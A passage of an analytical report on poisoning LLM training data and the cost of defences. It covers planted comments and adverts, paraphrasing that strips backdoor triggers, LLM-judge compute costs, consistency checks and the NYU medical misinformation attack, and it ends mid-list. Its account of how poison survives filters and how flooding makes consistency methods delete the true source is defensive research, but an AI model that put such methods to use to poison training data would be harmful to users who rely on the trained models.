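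### Why planted comments fare much like real ones

Graf and colleagues found that 7.2% of pages with the original comments survived filtering, compared with 5.5% of pages with planted comments. They do not consider the difference significant, although pages with planted comments survived about a quarter less often.

The outcomes are similar because the filters evaluate each page as a whole. On the imaginary health blog, a comment of 37.5 words would be less than 5% of the text. It could hardly change the page's length, share of symbols or average word vector. If the article passes the filters, the comment stays in the corpus with it.

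One of the researchers' test comments was that gravity does not exist in Australia. The page containing it scored about 300 times the minimum for its topic. When the researchers had a language model revise such comments over several rounds, using the filters' results as feedback, the comments did not survive significantly more often. This also suggests that the surrounding page matters more than the wording of the comment. Stricter limits on the whole page would remove good articles along with bad comments, so a developer has to separate the comments from the article before filtering.

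### Why adverts do not arrive

Automated advertising also lets outsiders place text on other people's websites. An advertiser buys space through an exchange, and the site's owner usually doesn't see the advert in advance. An attacker could buy adverts containing poison, but Graf and colleagues found that advert text never reaches the corpus.

Researchers examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl. Nearly 93% were empty placeholders, 0.15% were image banners, and they could not classify most of the rest. None of the slots contained a text advert. The advertising exchange chooses an advert only when a browser opens the page and runs its JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't do.

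A crawler that runs JavaScript would hardly capture more of the adverts' text. The researchers opened 10,000 pages in an automated browser, and 76% of the advert slots filled with a frame from another website. Browsers keep the contents of such frames separate from the page for security, so the advert's words don't appear in the page's text. About 6% of the slots added text to the page, but it was Google's own suggested links and stray program code, none of it written by an advertiser.

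The study left out sponsored articles and adverts that a site's owner places directly. An extractor would probably keep a sponsored article, because it is part of the page like any other. But the owner has to accept each one, so placing many of them is harder.

### What happens when a model rewrites the page

Besides filtering web pages, some developers have a language model rewrite them in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tested whether this removes poison. They planted four kinds of poison in pages that had already passed the filters, using 257 to 310 pages for each kind. Then they had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

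| Kind of poison | What had to survive | Share of pages where it survived |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | The trigger and the gibberish | 1.2% |
| A repeated instruction after a trigger | The exact repetition | 1.0% |
| A harmful answer after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| A harmful answer after a trigger | The content of the answer | 70.0% |
| A claim that one company is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

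Paraphrasing changes the form of a text and is supposed to preserve its meaning. Random characters have no meaning, so they disappear, while a claim about a company stays in about two thirds of the pages. When the model paraphrased harmful answers, it usually kept the content and dropped the trigger. That would break most backdoors of this kind, because training can't link a behaviour to a missing trigger.

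The result may not hold for every backdoor. Graf and colleagues used rare strings as triggers, which paraphrasing tends to remove. The stronger trigger in the agent experiment by Hu and colleagues was a kind of text that users write naturally, and a paraphrasing model might well keep it.

Rewriting can also make false claims harder to catch. It gives them the encyclopedic style that raised scores in the experiment by Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, and it removes spelling mistakes, odd formatting and other traces that might have led a reader to doubt the source. Developers should therefore filter pages before rewriting them.

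Rewritten text is already part of training data. About 5.9% of Olmo 3's midtraining mix consists of multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o mini wrote from Reddit posts and the comments below them. Ettinger and colleagues chose forums on academic subjects, which probably excludes groups that post hoaxes. But if a false comment passed this selection, it could be marked as the correct answer to a question, and each document carries much more weight in midtraining than in pretraining.

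## Why checking meaning costs so much more than checking form

Surface cleaning is cheap because a program can count words and symbols without understanding them. To check what documents claim, a developer needs a language model to read them, a way to find other documents on the same subject, a test of whether the claims can all be true together, and some standard of truth. Reading documents and finding related ones mostly take computing power, which keeps getting cheaper, but cheaper computing helps much less with testing consistency or setting a standard of truth.

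### Reading every document

When a language model reads a token, it uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters performs about 2N operations per token. This estimate goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Training also requires calculating how to adjust the parameters. This takes about twice as many operations as reading, or 4N, because, as *CWM* (2025) explains, each layer needs one calculation for its parameters and another for its inputs. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token in total, and *Truncate or Not?* (2026) still uses the same figures.

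Suppose a developer plans to train a model with M parameters on D tokens, and first has an LLM judge with J parameters read all of them. The cost of reading, as a share of the cost of training, is

2JD / 6MD = J / (3M).

The ratio of judging compute to training compute doesn't depend on the size of the corpus. A judge as large as the model being trained adds a third to the training compute. If the model has 7 billion parameters and the judge has 70 billion, the ratio is 70/21, so reading the corpus takes more than three times as much compute as the training run. A judge with 0.6 billion parameters would add just under 3% for the same model.

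The formula is rough because it leaves out the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, which matters mainly in very long documents. Real training runs can also need more than 6N operations per token. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) measured 8.32 operations per parameter per token, mostly because the program repeated some calculations to save memory. At that rate, an equal-sized judge adds 24% to the training computation. But a judge that writes out its reasons before giving a verdict needs extra computation for every token it writes.

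Word-based classifiers need far less computation than language models. The vectors in *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) hold 256 numbers each and cover phrases of up to three words, so scoring a page takes roughly 3 × 256 = 768 additions per word. A model with 7 billion parameters performs 14 billion operations per token, about 18 million times as many. Even simple uses of a language model are slow by comparison. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used word frequencies to filter documents instead of perplexity, which a model has to calculate for each document, and cut the time by a factor of more than 1,000.

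A developer can save money by using a model to check only the documents that a cheap filter has selected. *Deep Ignorance* tried to keep dangerous biological knowledge out of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. It first selected documents containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178 scientific terms, about 8% of the pretraining corpus, and then ran a small classifier on only those documents. In total, this added 0.83% to the training compute, and about two thirds of that addition came from using a much larger model to prepare the classifier's training examples.

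That method works because dangerous biology has its own vocabulary, but a false sentence about zeltarin uses the same words as a true one. If the developer already knew that drugs were the target, a word list could narrow the search to documents about drugs, but it couldn't separate correct doses from wrong ones.

In late September 2026, OpenAI charged $0.10 per million tokens read by GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest GPT-6 model, and half that for batch jobs, where the customer submits many requests together and waits for the results. In late November, Google Cloud charged $0.125 per million tokens for batch reading by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. One pass over the 5.93 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's pretraining mix would cost about $297,000 at OpenAI's batch rate and $741,000 at Google's. A leading company could easily afford this, but many university groups could not. One dollar pays for reading about 13,000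 documents at OpenAI's batch rate, whereas it paid for running Dolma 3's fixed rules on 22 million pages.

### Comparing documents with each other

Checking documents one at a time can't reveal that two pages give incompatible advice about kidney patients. Finding such conflicts requires comparing documents, and a corpus of n documents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or about 5 × 10¹⁷ for a billion documents.

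The search for near-copies involves the same number of pairs, but MinHash avoids checking them all because copies share most of their word sequences. Contradictory pages may share hardly any, as with "Start on 10 mg" and "must not take zeltarin", so no simple fingerprint will match them.

The practical alternative is to split each document into separate claims and use a search engine to find the claims most likely to conflict with each one. If every document contains 20 claims and the search returns 10 candidates for each, a billion documents require

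10⁹ × 20 × 10 = 2 × 10¹¹ comparisons.

The table below estimates the cost at OpenAI's batch prices of $0.05 per million tokens read and $0.25 per million written. It assumes 1,500 tokens per document (about the average in Olmo 3's mix), 20 tokens per claim, and 100 tokens read per comparison. It leaves out the cost of building and running the search engine.

| Step, for a billion documents | Amount of work | Approximate cost |
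|---|---|---|
| Run the fixed surface rules | 10⁹ documents | $45 |
| Read every document once | 1.5 × 10¹² tokens read | $75,000 |
| Write out 20 claims per document | 4 × 10¹¹ tokens written | $100,000 |
| Compare each claim with 10 candidates | 2 × 10¹¹ comparisons | $1 million |
| Compare every pair of documents | 5 × 10¹⁷ comparisons | $75 trillion |

Comparing every pair would cost a large share of the world's annual economic output. Searching first cuts the cost to that of an ordinary research project, but the judge can't catch contradictions that the search misses.

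Twenty claims per document is a low estimate. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to split 10,000 Wikipedia passages of at most 320 characters into 89,300 claims, or nearly nine per passage. If other text were as dense, an average document in Olmo 3's mix would contain around 200 claims, and the comparisons would cost $10 million. A developer who checks only 20 has to choose which 20, and an attacker can put the false dose in a minor sentence.

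So many comparisons also produce many false alarms. If the judge wrongly reports a contradiction in one comparison out of 1,000, then 2 × 10¹¹ comparisons produce 200 million false alarms. *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (2025) similarly argues that pairwise checks are impractical on large sets because adding statements makes it more likely that at least one pair will be flagged.

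### Claims that conflict only together

Some contradictions don't show up in any pair. Imagine that three websites each publish one of these statements:

1. Every drug in trial A was approved.
2. Zeltarin was in trial A.
3. Zeltarin was never approved.

Any two of the three statements can be true together. If zeltarin was in the trial and every drug in the trial was approved, then zeltarin was approved. If every drug in the trial was approved and zeltarin never was, then zeltarin wasn't in the trial. If zeltarin was in the trial and was never approved, then not every drug in the trial was approved. All three statements can't be true together, but a judge that compares them two at a time will never find the conflict.

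Checking every group of three claims is infeasible without a search, because the 20 billion claims in the example corpus form about 1.3 × 10³⁰ such groups. But a search for claims about zeltarin would probably miss the first statement, because it doesn't mention zeltarin.

A conflict can be even harder to find in a larger group of claims. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) describes a chain of claims similar to this example. A hundred houses stand in a ring, and each household votes for one of two parties. A hundred pages, one for each pair of neighbours, report whether the two households voted the same way or differently. Following the reports once around the ring has to lead back to the first household's vote, so the pages can all be true only if the number of "differently" reports is even. Any 99 of the pages are consistent.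 Changing a single report makes a consistent set of 100 inconsistent, and nothing in that report shows that it is the false one.

Computer scientists study the general problem as Boolean satisfiability. It asks whether some way of marking each basic fact as true or false makes every statement in a set true. In the drug example, let p stand for "zeltarin was in trial A" and q for "zeltarin was approved". For zeltarin, the statements become

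(not p) or q,  p,  not q.

There are only four combinations of true and false to try, and none satisfies all three statements. With n basic facts there are 2ⁿ combinations. Thirty facts give about a billion, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the visible universe.

Programs called solvers use shortcuts and often settle large practical problems quickly. But nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. He and colleagues prove that finding the largest set of claims that can all be true is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it could also be used to quickly solve satisfiability and thousands of other problems for which no fast method is known.

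This proof concerns the worst case, and contradictions on the web are probably much simpler than a ring of a hundred houses. In practice, most of the difficulty is in finding the few related claims among billions and reliably judging whether they contradict each other.

He and colleagues tested the second of these. They gave seven language models sets of about 30 claims with planted contradictions and asked for the largest subset that could all be true. The models usually noticed that something was wrong but deleted too much. On claims that differed by small factual edits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 61.7% of the claims it should have kept, and Claude Opus 4.6 kept 57.4%. When a program called the models repeatedly to narrow down each conflict, Sonnet 4.5 kept 95.7% and Opus 4.6 kept 96.8%. On a second test set with simpler contradictions, Opus 4.6 kept 98.4% even in a single pass.

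Newer models would probably do better in a single pass, but 30 claims is a tiny set. Comparing every pair takes 435 checks for 30 claims and 4,950 for 100, and still misses conflicts like the one about trial A.

### Ambiguity, time and context

A solver needs statements in which every word has one fixed meaning, and web pages rarely contain them. The three statements about zeltarin might all be true. European regulators may have approved every drug in trial A, while the "never approved" page may be about the United States. Or its author may have written it in 2019, two years before the approval. To decide whether the statements conflict, a judge has to find out who approved what, where and when, and the pages may not include that information.

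Semnani and colleagues found these problems throughout Wikipedia. Their automatic systems confused people who shared a name, treated rounded numbers as contradictions of exact ones, and compared facts from different years. The systems also mistook reports of what somebody believes for statements about the world, and flagged cases in which scholars disagree.

The best fully automatic system reached an AUROC of 75.1%. Given one claim that contradicts something in Wikipedia and one that doesn't, it would score the contradictory claim higher about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The system used GPT-4o, and newer models would probably do better, but they still couldn't recover a date that the author left out.

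To estimate how often Wikipedia contradicts itself, the researchers drew 700 claims at random. Their tool flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 of these, or 3.3% of the sample. Allowing for chance, they estimate that 1.6% to 5.0% of claims in the whole English encyclopedia are contradicted elsewhere in it, or 37.6 million to 121.9 million claims. The true number may be higher, since the tool can miss contradictions.

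These figures imply that English Wikipedia, which is only a tiny part of a pretraining corpus, contains about 2.4 billion claims, of which the tool would flag about 150 million. If a person could settle each one in a minute, the job would take 2.5 million hours, or a year's work for about 1,400 people.

Almost all of these contradictions are presumably honest mistakes. In a larger collection of confirmed cases, more than half were conflicting numbers, and many of those differed by exactly one, often in a date. A defender looking for 250 poisoned documents would have to find them among millions of ordinary errors, such as wrong birth years. Deleting every claim involved in a contradiction would also delete the correct claim in most pairs.

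### No complete reference for truth

A contradiction shows that at least one claim is wrong. To find out which, the judge needs a reliable reference, but no reference covers everything people write about. Automated fact-checkers often use Wikipedia, which itself contains tens of millions of contradictory claims.

An LLM judge can recognise many false statements without looking anything up. It would probably flag the claim that Texas is smaller than California. It is much less useful for topics like a rare drug or a village election, where few sources exist and planted text has the most influence. Most of the judge's training data also came from the web. If poisoned pages in that data taught it a false claim, it may approve later pages that repeat the claim.

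Even a judge that knew every fact couldn't clean a corpus by deleting every false sentence, because many false sentences belong there. Novels consist largely of statements about people who never lived. Court transcripts can include false testimony, and fact-checking articles repeat rumours to refute them. Chemistry books from the 1770s explain fire by a substance called phlogiston, which does not exist, and a model trained without them would learn less about how chemists discovered their mistake. When experts disagree, some published claims must be wrong, but nobody can yet say which.

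The judge therefore has to decide whether a document presents a false claim as true. The answer depends on who is speaking, when the text was written and what kind of text it is. Satire, such as the Reddit group's false news, is especially hard to judge because it imitates sincere writing.

Training a classifier on examples of real and fake news takes little computing, but it is not a reliable substitute for checking meaning. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) examined such classifiers on a widely used collection of news articles. Preparing 27,177 articles took about 12 seconds on one ordinary processor, and training the main classifier took less than half a second more. But the near-perfect accuracy that such classifiers reach on this collection owes much to shortcuts, which are patterns of wording that happen to separate its real articles from its fake ones. The main classifier was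 fast because it checked form, but it failed when the topic changed because it had learned what fake news looked like in one collection.

### Agreement is not truth

A consistency check can't replace a reference, because it only compares documents with each other, and false claims can agree. If an attacker publishes 200 pages that all give the same false maximum dose of zeltarin, 400 mg, with matching dosing tables and patient stories, a consistency check of those pages will find nothing wrong.

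The official leaflet contradicts the attacker's pages, giving a limit of 40 mg. But a search that returns 10 candidates for each claim may miss the leaflet, because the 10 pages most similar to one of the attacker's pages are likely to be the attacker's other pages. Each false page then appears to have 10 others supporting it.

If the judge does see the leaflet, the outcome can be worse. The method of He and colleagues aims to keep as many claims as possible while removing every contradiction. Suppose nine pages give the limit as 400 mg and the leaflet gives it as 40 mg. Deleting the leaflet resolves the contradiction by removing one claim, while deleting the false pages removes nine. The method therefore deletes the leaflet, even if the judge makes no mistakes. A filter that looks for unusual claims would also delete it, because false claims outnumber true ones on a flooded topic.

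He and colleagues recognise this problem, writing that "consistency should not be equated with truth" and warning that automatic deletion may suppress valid minority evidence. They suggest giving each claim a weight, so that removing one from a reliable source carries a larger penalty. The leaflet would survive only if its weight were more than nine times that of a false page, or more than 40,000 times against a publisher with 40,000 such pages.

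Counting all the pages from one owner as a single source would limit the weight needed. Provenance would then provide the protection, and the consistency check would only show where to apply it.

Some poison, such as the stories about a second tablet or gibberish after a trigger, also contains no claim that a reference could refute. Even perfect checks of truth and consistency could miss both.

### What falling prices can remove

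It is easy to overestimate the compute needed for reading, because a developer needs to screen a corpus only once and can then train many models on it. If k models of the same size share the corpus, the compute for reading falls to J/(3kM) of their combined training compute. The judge also needs to read each page only once, even if the developer repeats that page seven times in training.

Surface cleaning reduces the cost much further, because the judge then has to read only the pages that remain. For Olmo 3, about one web page in 26 remained. If the same share of a monthly Common Crawl archive were kept, and those pages were of average length, GPT-6 Luna could read them for less than $7,000.

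Saved verdicts cover only the question that the developer asked the judge. If researchers later describe a new kind of poison, the judge has to read the corpus again.

Reading also keeps getting cheaper. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by about 80%, to $0.20 per million tokens read. By late September, GPT-6 Luna cost half as much. Du's *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that, over a longer period, token prices for the cheapest class of models halve about every 1.1 years.

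In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate that between April 2024 and November 2025 the price of reaching a given benchmark score with the most cost-effective models fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. On a test of difficult science questions, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. But the cost of running the best model available rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because newer models were larger and wrote more tokens while reasoning. A developer will therefore pay much less for a judge as good as last year's, but may pay more each year to keep using the strongest one.

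Cheaper chips lower the cost of both reading and training, so the ratio J/(3M) stays the same. Reading becomes cheaper relative to training only when smaller judges become good enough or the models being trained get larger. Both have been happening, and the cost of reading is no longer a convincing reason for a large developer to leave a corpus unread.

Whether falling prices make comparisons affordable depends on the method. Checking each claim against 10 candidates costs about a million dollars in the example, and that cost falls in proportion to the price. Comparing every pair would remain unaffordable for decades. If prices kept halving every 1.1 years, the cost would take about 29 years to fall from $75 trillion to $1 million, and a corpus that doubled in size during that time would contain four times as many pairs.

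Cheaper computing helps even less with checking logical consistency in the worst case. Each additional fact doubles the number of true-or-false combinations, so if the price of computing halves, an exhaustive search on the same budget can cover only one more fact. Cheaper judges do make it affordable to examine many small groups of claims several times, which probably covers most contradictions that matter, provided the search puts the right claims in the same group.

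Even if reading cost nothing, the developer would still lack a reference for what is true. A free judge could compare every page about zeltarin with the official leaflet, but somebody would still have to obtain the leaflet, decide to trust it over 200 websites and replace it when the manufacturer changes the dose. For subjects without an official document, the developer needs experts, whose time does not get cheaper when the price of tokens falls.

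## Ways to check meaning at a price one can pay

A developer can now afford to have a cheap model read a whole corpus, but not to compare every claim in it with every other or to hire an expert for every subject. The practical answer is a cascade, in which cheap tests are used to select documents for more expensive ones. A team would start with the subjects where false text does the most damage and train small classifiers to find documents about them. It would then compare the claims in those documents with a trusted reference or, if none exists, search for contradictions.

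### Choosing topics by harm

Checks for meaning should start with text on medicine, computer security, elections and program code, where errors can do more harm than a wrong release date for a film. A false maximum dose can kill a patient, voters given the wrong polling date can miss their chance to vote, and a flaw in a popular code example can end up in thousands of programs.

These topics are still very broad, but users' questions can help narrow them. Yandex, a Russian technology company, used such questions to build tests of medical and legal knowledge for the model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026). It started with anonymised questions to its assistant and prioritised subjects that came up often and on which the model made serious mistakes. A defender could prioritise subjects the same way to decide which pages to check.

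The number of errors on a subject is a poor guide to the harm they do. Semnani and colleagues found that contradictions are more common in Wikipedia's history articles than in its articles on mathematics or technology. A team that started with the subjects with the highest error rates would check the dates of medieval battles before security advice, even though errors in security advice can do more harm.

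Some developers have not yet taken this step. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a new language model, reports removing duplicates, sexual content and personal data from the pretraining corpus, but leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" for the future.

Checking only selected topics leaves most of the corpus unchecked, and an attacker can put a false dose on a cooking page or pick a topic that isn't on the list. It also does little against backdoors, because the documents used to plant them can be about anything.

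### Training a small judge to imitate a large one

A developer can use distillation to find the chosen topics. A large model labels a sample of documents, and the developer trains a small classifier to predict those labels, then runs it on the whole corpus.

The best-known example is FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb. In 2024, Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 70B, a Meta model, score 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They trained a small classifier on 410,000 of these scores and tested it on the rest. Running it on FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 hours on H100 GPUs, and the pages that scored at least 3 came to 1.3 trillion tokens. The classifier picked out such pages with an F1 score of 82%. F1 combines precision P and recall R in one figure:

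F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The researchers treated Llama's scores as the correct answers, so the 82% measures how well the classifier agreed with Llama. It doesn't show whether the pages were true, or even whether Llama's scores for educational value were accurate.

In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 70B rate 500,000 English and French documents as low, medium or high quality by six criteria, including factual reliability. A small classifier trained on these ratings reached an F1 score of 75% and took about 800 GPU-hours to process a billion French documents.

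In the researchers' tests, the small classifier gave a low rating to 922 (63%) of the 1,462 documents that Llama had rated low. Deleting only the documents it rated low would therefore leave more than a third of Llama's low-rated documents in the corpus. Deleting everything the classifier rated low or medium would remove 95% of them, but it would also remove 74% of all the test documents.

Even if the small classifier agreed perfectly with Llama, it would not reliably catch a false dose. Llama rated the documents without looking anything up, and its single overall label combined six criteria, of which accuracy was only one, so a clear and detailed page could get a good rating despite a wrong number. The classifier also received only the first 512 tokens of each document, or about 380 words. On the imaginary health blog, a stranger's comment about zeltarin follows an 800-word article, so the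 classifier would not process the comment at all.

A small classifier is better used only to detect properties evident from a page's text, such as whether the page is about medicine and whether it gives specific advice. It can't learn from labels on pages about other drugs whether the limit for zeltarin is 40 mg or 400 mg.

### Filters that remove a whole topic

Small classifiers have done well at keeping dangerous knowledge out of models. *Deep Ignorance* reports that models trained on a filtered corpus had much less knowledge of biological threats and were no worse at unrelated tasks. The filter added less than 1% to the training compute. The models also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much training as models with earlier safeguards could withstand. They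 could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

The strictest version of the filter deleted every document that the word list selected, about 8% of the pretraining corpus, without using a classifier. A developer can accept that loss if the model doesn't need the topic.

Anthropic ran a similar experiment with text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., 2025) compares several ways of recognising such text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions, had the best F1 score, 0.96, but was too expensive to run on the whole corpus. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94, so the researchers used it.

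Filtering with the small model lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, accuracy above chance fell by a third. Other abilities did not fall significantly.

Chen and colleagues also combined the small model and Sonnet in a two-step filter. Models trained on the filtered text scored slightly higher on the dangerous questions than models trained on unfiltered text, even though Sonnet had done best in the earlier comparison. They suspect that the comparison was misleading because language models had written all the test documents, which differed from real web pages. A team that distils a judge should therefore test it on real pages that people have labelled.

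In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual passages instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their 224-million-parameter classifier marks every token as medical or not. It reached an F1 score of 0.894, compared with 0.812 for a larger general-purpose model, partly because half of its pretraining text came from medical papers.

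Filtering worked better as the models got larger. With the marked tokens removed, the largest model was as poor at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about a 7,000th of the compute. Removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting the compute by a factor of only about 30. Weak classifiers were still useful with a lower threshold for deletion, which removed more harmless text but missed less medical text.

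*DETER* (2026) combines filtering with suppression, which trains the model to do badly on the unwanted topic. The experiments again used medicine as the topic, with models of up to about a billion parameters. They do not establish how much the classifier's mistakes matter.

All these filters remove text by topic, whether or not it is true. A filter that removes medical text would delete the correct leaflet for zeltarin along with the false pages. The resulting model would lack medical knowledge, which would not make it safe. One of the models that Rathi and Radford trained on filtered text gave a user a response that described dry lips as a possible symptom of cancer.

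A topic filter can also make more mistakes than a poison filter and still work. A model learns medicine from millions of pages, so it probably won't learn the subject if a few thousand get past the filter, whereas 250 pages can be enough to create a simple backdoor.

Removing passages could still help against planted text. If a classifier could flag the stranger's comment on the health blog, a developer could delete it and keep the article. Nobody has yet tested this with false claims.

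### The NYU attack on medical models

Once a team has found the documents that matter, it needs something to check them against. In the most informative experiment, from New York University, Alber, Yang and colleagues tested an attack with false medical text and a way to catch the harm it does (*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, 2025).

The attack targeted the Pile, an open training dataset. The researchers first divided its sources by whether an outsider could add unchecked text. They considered the medical papers in PubMed safe but Common Crawl, GitHub and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange vulnerable. Most mentions of medical terms came from PubMed, but a significant share came from Common Crawl.

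The researchers then had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, write false medical articles, and trained their own models on data in which these articles replaced some of the original text. In the smallest attack that worked, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 100 billion tokens, of which one million, or 0.001%, were false text about vaccines. Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes the paper's finding that the model's harmful output rose by 4.8% and that the 2,000 articles cost $5 to generate.

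The poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks, which consist of exam questions and questions about research abstracts, each with a fixed set of answers. The researchers found the harm by reading what the models wrote when prompted about vaccines and other medical subjects. An exam that covers all of medicine probably includes few questions about the claims an attacker has planted.

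According to Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a repost of a news report, larger attacks also worsened the models' answers on medical subjects that the false articles hadn't targeted. The researchers estimated that the same attack on Llama 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. This estimate assumes that the attack's success depends on the share of training data that is poisoned. If it depends on the number of poisoned articles instead, as it does for simple backdoors, an attacker might need far fewer, but nobody has tested this with medical falsehoods.

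The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* describes three attempts to repair poisoned models after training, none of which significantly reduced the harmful output. The researchers instructed a poisoned model to follow the best medical evidence, gave it relevant PubMed abstracts, and fine-tuned a more heavily poisoned model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. The first two might have worked better on assistants trained to follow instructions.

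### How the graph check works

The researchers had more success with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triplets of two concepts and the relation between them, such as "aspirin / may treat / headache". Theirs contained 21,706 medical concepts and 416,302 triplets, which a program had extracted from PubMed. The check has four steps:

1. GPT-4 reads a passage and writes out its medical claims as triplets.
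2. A smaller model turns each part of a triplet into a vector and finds the closest concept or relation in the graph, so that "lung cancer" can match "lung carcinoma".
3. A program looks up the matched triplet. If the graph contains it, the claim passes, and otherwise the program marks it as potentially harmful.
4. For negative claims, the program reverses the verdict. "Aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" passes because the graph has no triplet in which aspirin treats it.

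Alber and colleagues report that this check caught 91.9% of the harmful passages, with an F1 score of 85.7%. NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital system, says the check runs in almost real time on consumer hardware, although the tested version needed GPT-4 for the first step.

But the check screened the models' output, not the corpus, so the poison stays in the training data and each harmful answer has to be caught before a user sees it. Checking a corpus this way would be much harder, mainly because so few of its documents are false.

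The published figures allow an estimate of how many harmless passages the check flagged. The supplement gives a recall of 91.9%, a precision of 80.3% and an accuracy of 78.1%. Let h be the share of test passages that were harmful. The check missed 0.081h of the passages, and a precision of 80.3% means that it wrongly flagged another 0.225h. Together these errors make up the remaining 21.9%:

0.081h + 0.225h = 0.219.

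This gives h ≈ 0.715, so about 71% of the test passages were harmful. The wrongly flagged passages were about 16% of the total, or 56% of the harmless ones.

This may be tolerable for a hospital that would rather block a good answer than show a dangerous one. In a corpus of a million medical pages, of which 1,000 are false, the same check would flag about 919 of the false pages and 560,000 of the others, so only about one flagged page in 600 would be false.

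Gaps in the graph cause many of these false alarms. The researchers also tried UMLS, a medical vocabulary from the US National Institutes of Health, which contained only about 11% of the true relations in their test. With so many true relations missing, the check rejected almost everything. Recall rose to 94.5%, but by the same calculation about 92% of harmless passages also failed.

A graph can also be too coarse to catch a wrong dose. Relations such as "may treat" and "contraindication" don't record amounts, so the correct limit for zeltarin and the false one could both match the same triplet. A team would need a table of doses or the leaflets to catch the extra zero.

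For other topics, the reference might be an election office's website or a database of known security flaws. A developer can also run code, but a test will catch reversed logic only if someone has written down what the code should do.

### Searching for contradictions with CLAIRE

When there is no reference to check claims against, a team can search the corpus for claims that conflict with each other. Semnani and colleagues built a tool for this, CLAIRE, and used it to estimate that at least 3.3% of claims in English Wikipedia conflict with another claim there.

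One example concerns François de Bourbon-Montpensier, a French nobleman who received the title of duke in 1515. A table elsewhere in Wikipedia dates the creation of the title 23 years earlier. An ordinary fact-checker might stop after finding a passage that supports 1515, but CLAIRE keeps searching for evidence against the claim.

The system starts with one short claim and searches an index of all Wikipedia's passages, tables and fact boxes. A language model reads the 15 best results and chooses the next search, for up to ten steps. It can also gather information to tell apart two people with the same name or explain a technical term. The system then scores from 0 to 1 how likely the claim is to conflict with something else in Wikipedia, and shows the evidence.

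The researchers also used CLAIRE to build WikiCollide, a test set of real contradictions. They began with 89,300 claims from important Wikipedia articles and used a simple search and a language model to select 1,880 that might conflict with other text. Human annotators discarded claims that misrepresented their source, which left 955. They then judged these using CLAIRE's evidence and found contradictions for 331. They read an average of 21 passages before accepting a claim as consistent.

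Using GPT-4o, CLAIRE correctly classified 69.3% of the claims in WikiCollide's test set. Labeling every claim consistent would have been right 59% of the time. A simpler system, also using GPT-4o, searches once and has the model judge all the results together. It was right 69.0% of the time. For a large corpus, the simpler system is probably the better choice, because CLAIRE's extra steps cost more and improve accuracy only slightly.

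CLAIRE was more useful as an assistant. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors each spent half an hour looking for contradictions in one article with CLAIRE and half an hour on another article with any other tools they liked, including chatbots. They found 64.7% more contradictions with CLAIRE. The sample was small, and the researchers chose articles they knew contained several contradictions.

The editors also did work that CLAIRE can't do. People confirmed only about half of the contradictions it reported for the 3.3% estimate, and someone still has to check the original sources to resolve each real one. An editor can then correct the page, whereas a developer who only wants to clean a corpus can delete it or leave it out of the next training run.

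### What changes on the open web

Wikipedia is an unusually easy place to search for contradictions. It normally has one article per subject, its editors try to state facts neutrally, and articles cite their sources. On the open web, the search would also return novels, satire and outdated pages, and an attacker's own pages could crowd out the one that contradicts them.

A developer can avoid much of this by limiting the search to trusted documents, so that an attacker's pages can't support each other, however many there are. But this works only for subjects that the trusted documents cover, and an attacker who gets a page into the trusted collection does more damage than before.

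Most contradictions on the web may not need to be resolved. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports that models trained on contradictory answers tend to prefer the correct one. Its experiments include corpora in which each problem appears once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. The paper also warns that this tendency may fail when the errors are consistent with each other, as an attacker's pages usually are. A team should therefore spend less time on scattered mistakes, such as wrong birth years, and more on false claims that many pages repeat in the same form.

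### A cascade for a billion documents

Suppose a corpus contains a billion documents that have passed surface cleaning, with an average of 1,500 tokens each. Among them are 2,000 false medical articles, as many as in the NYU attack. A team could check the corpus in five stages:

1. A small classifier reads everything and selects documents about medicine, security, elections and code, which make up 10% of the corpus.
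2. A second small classifier selects the fifth of these that make specific factual claims.
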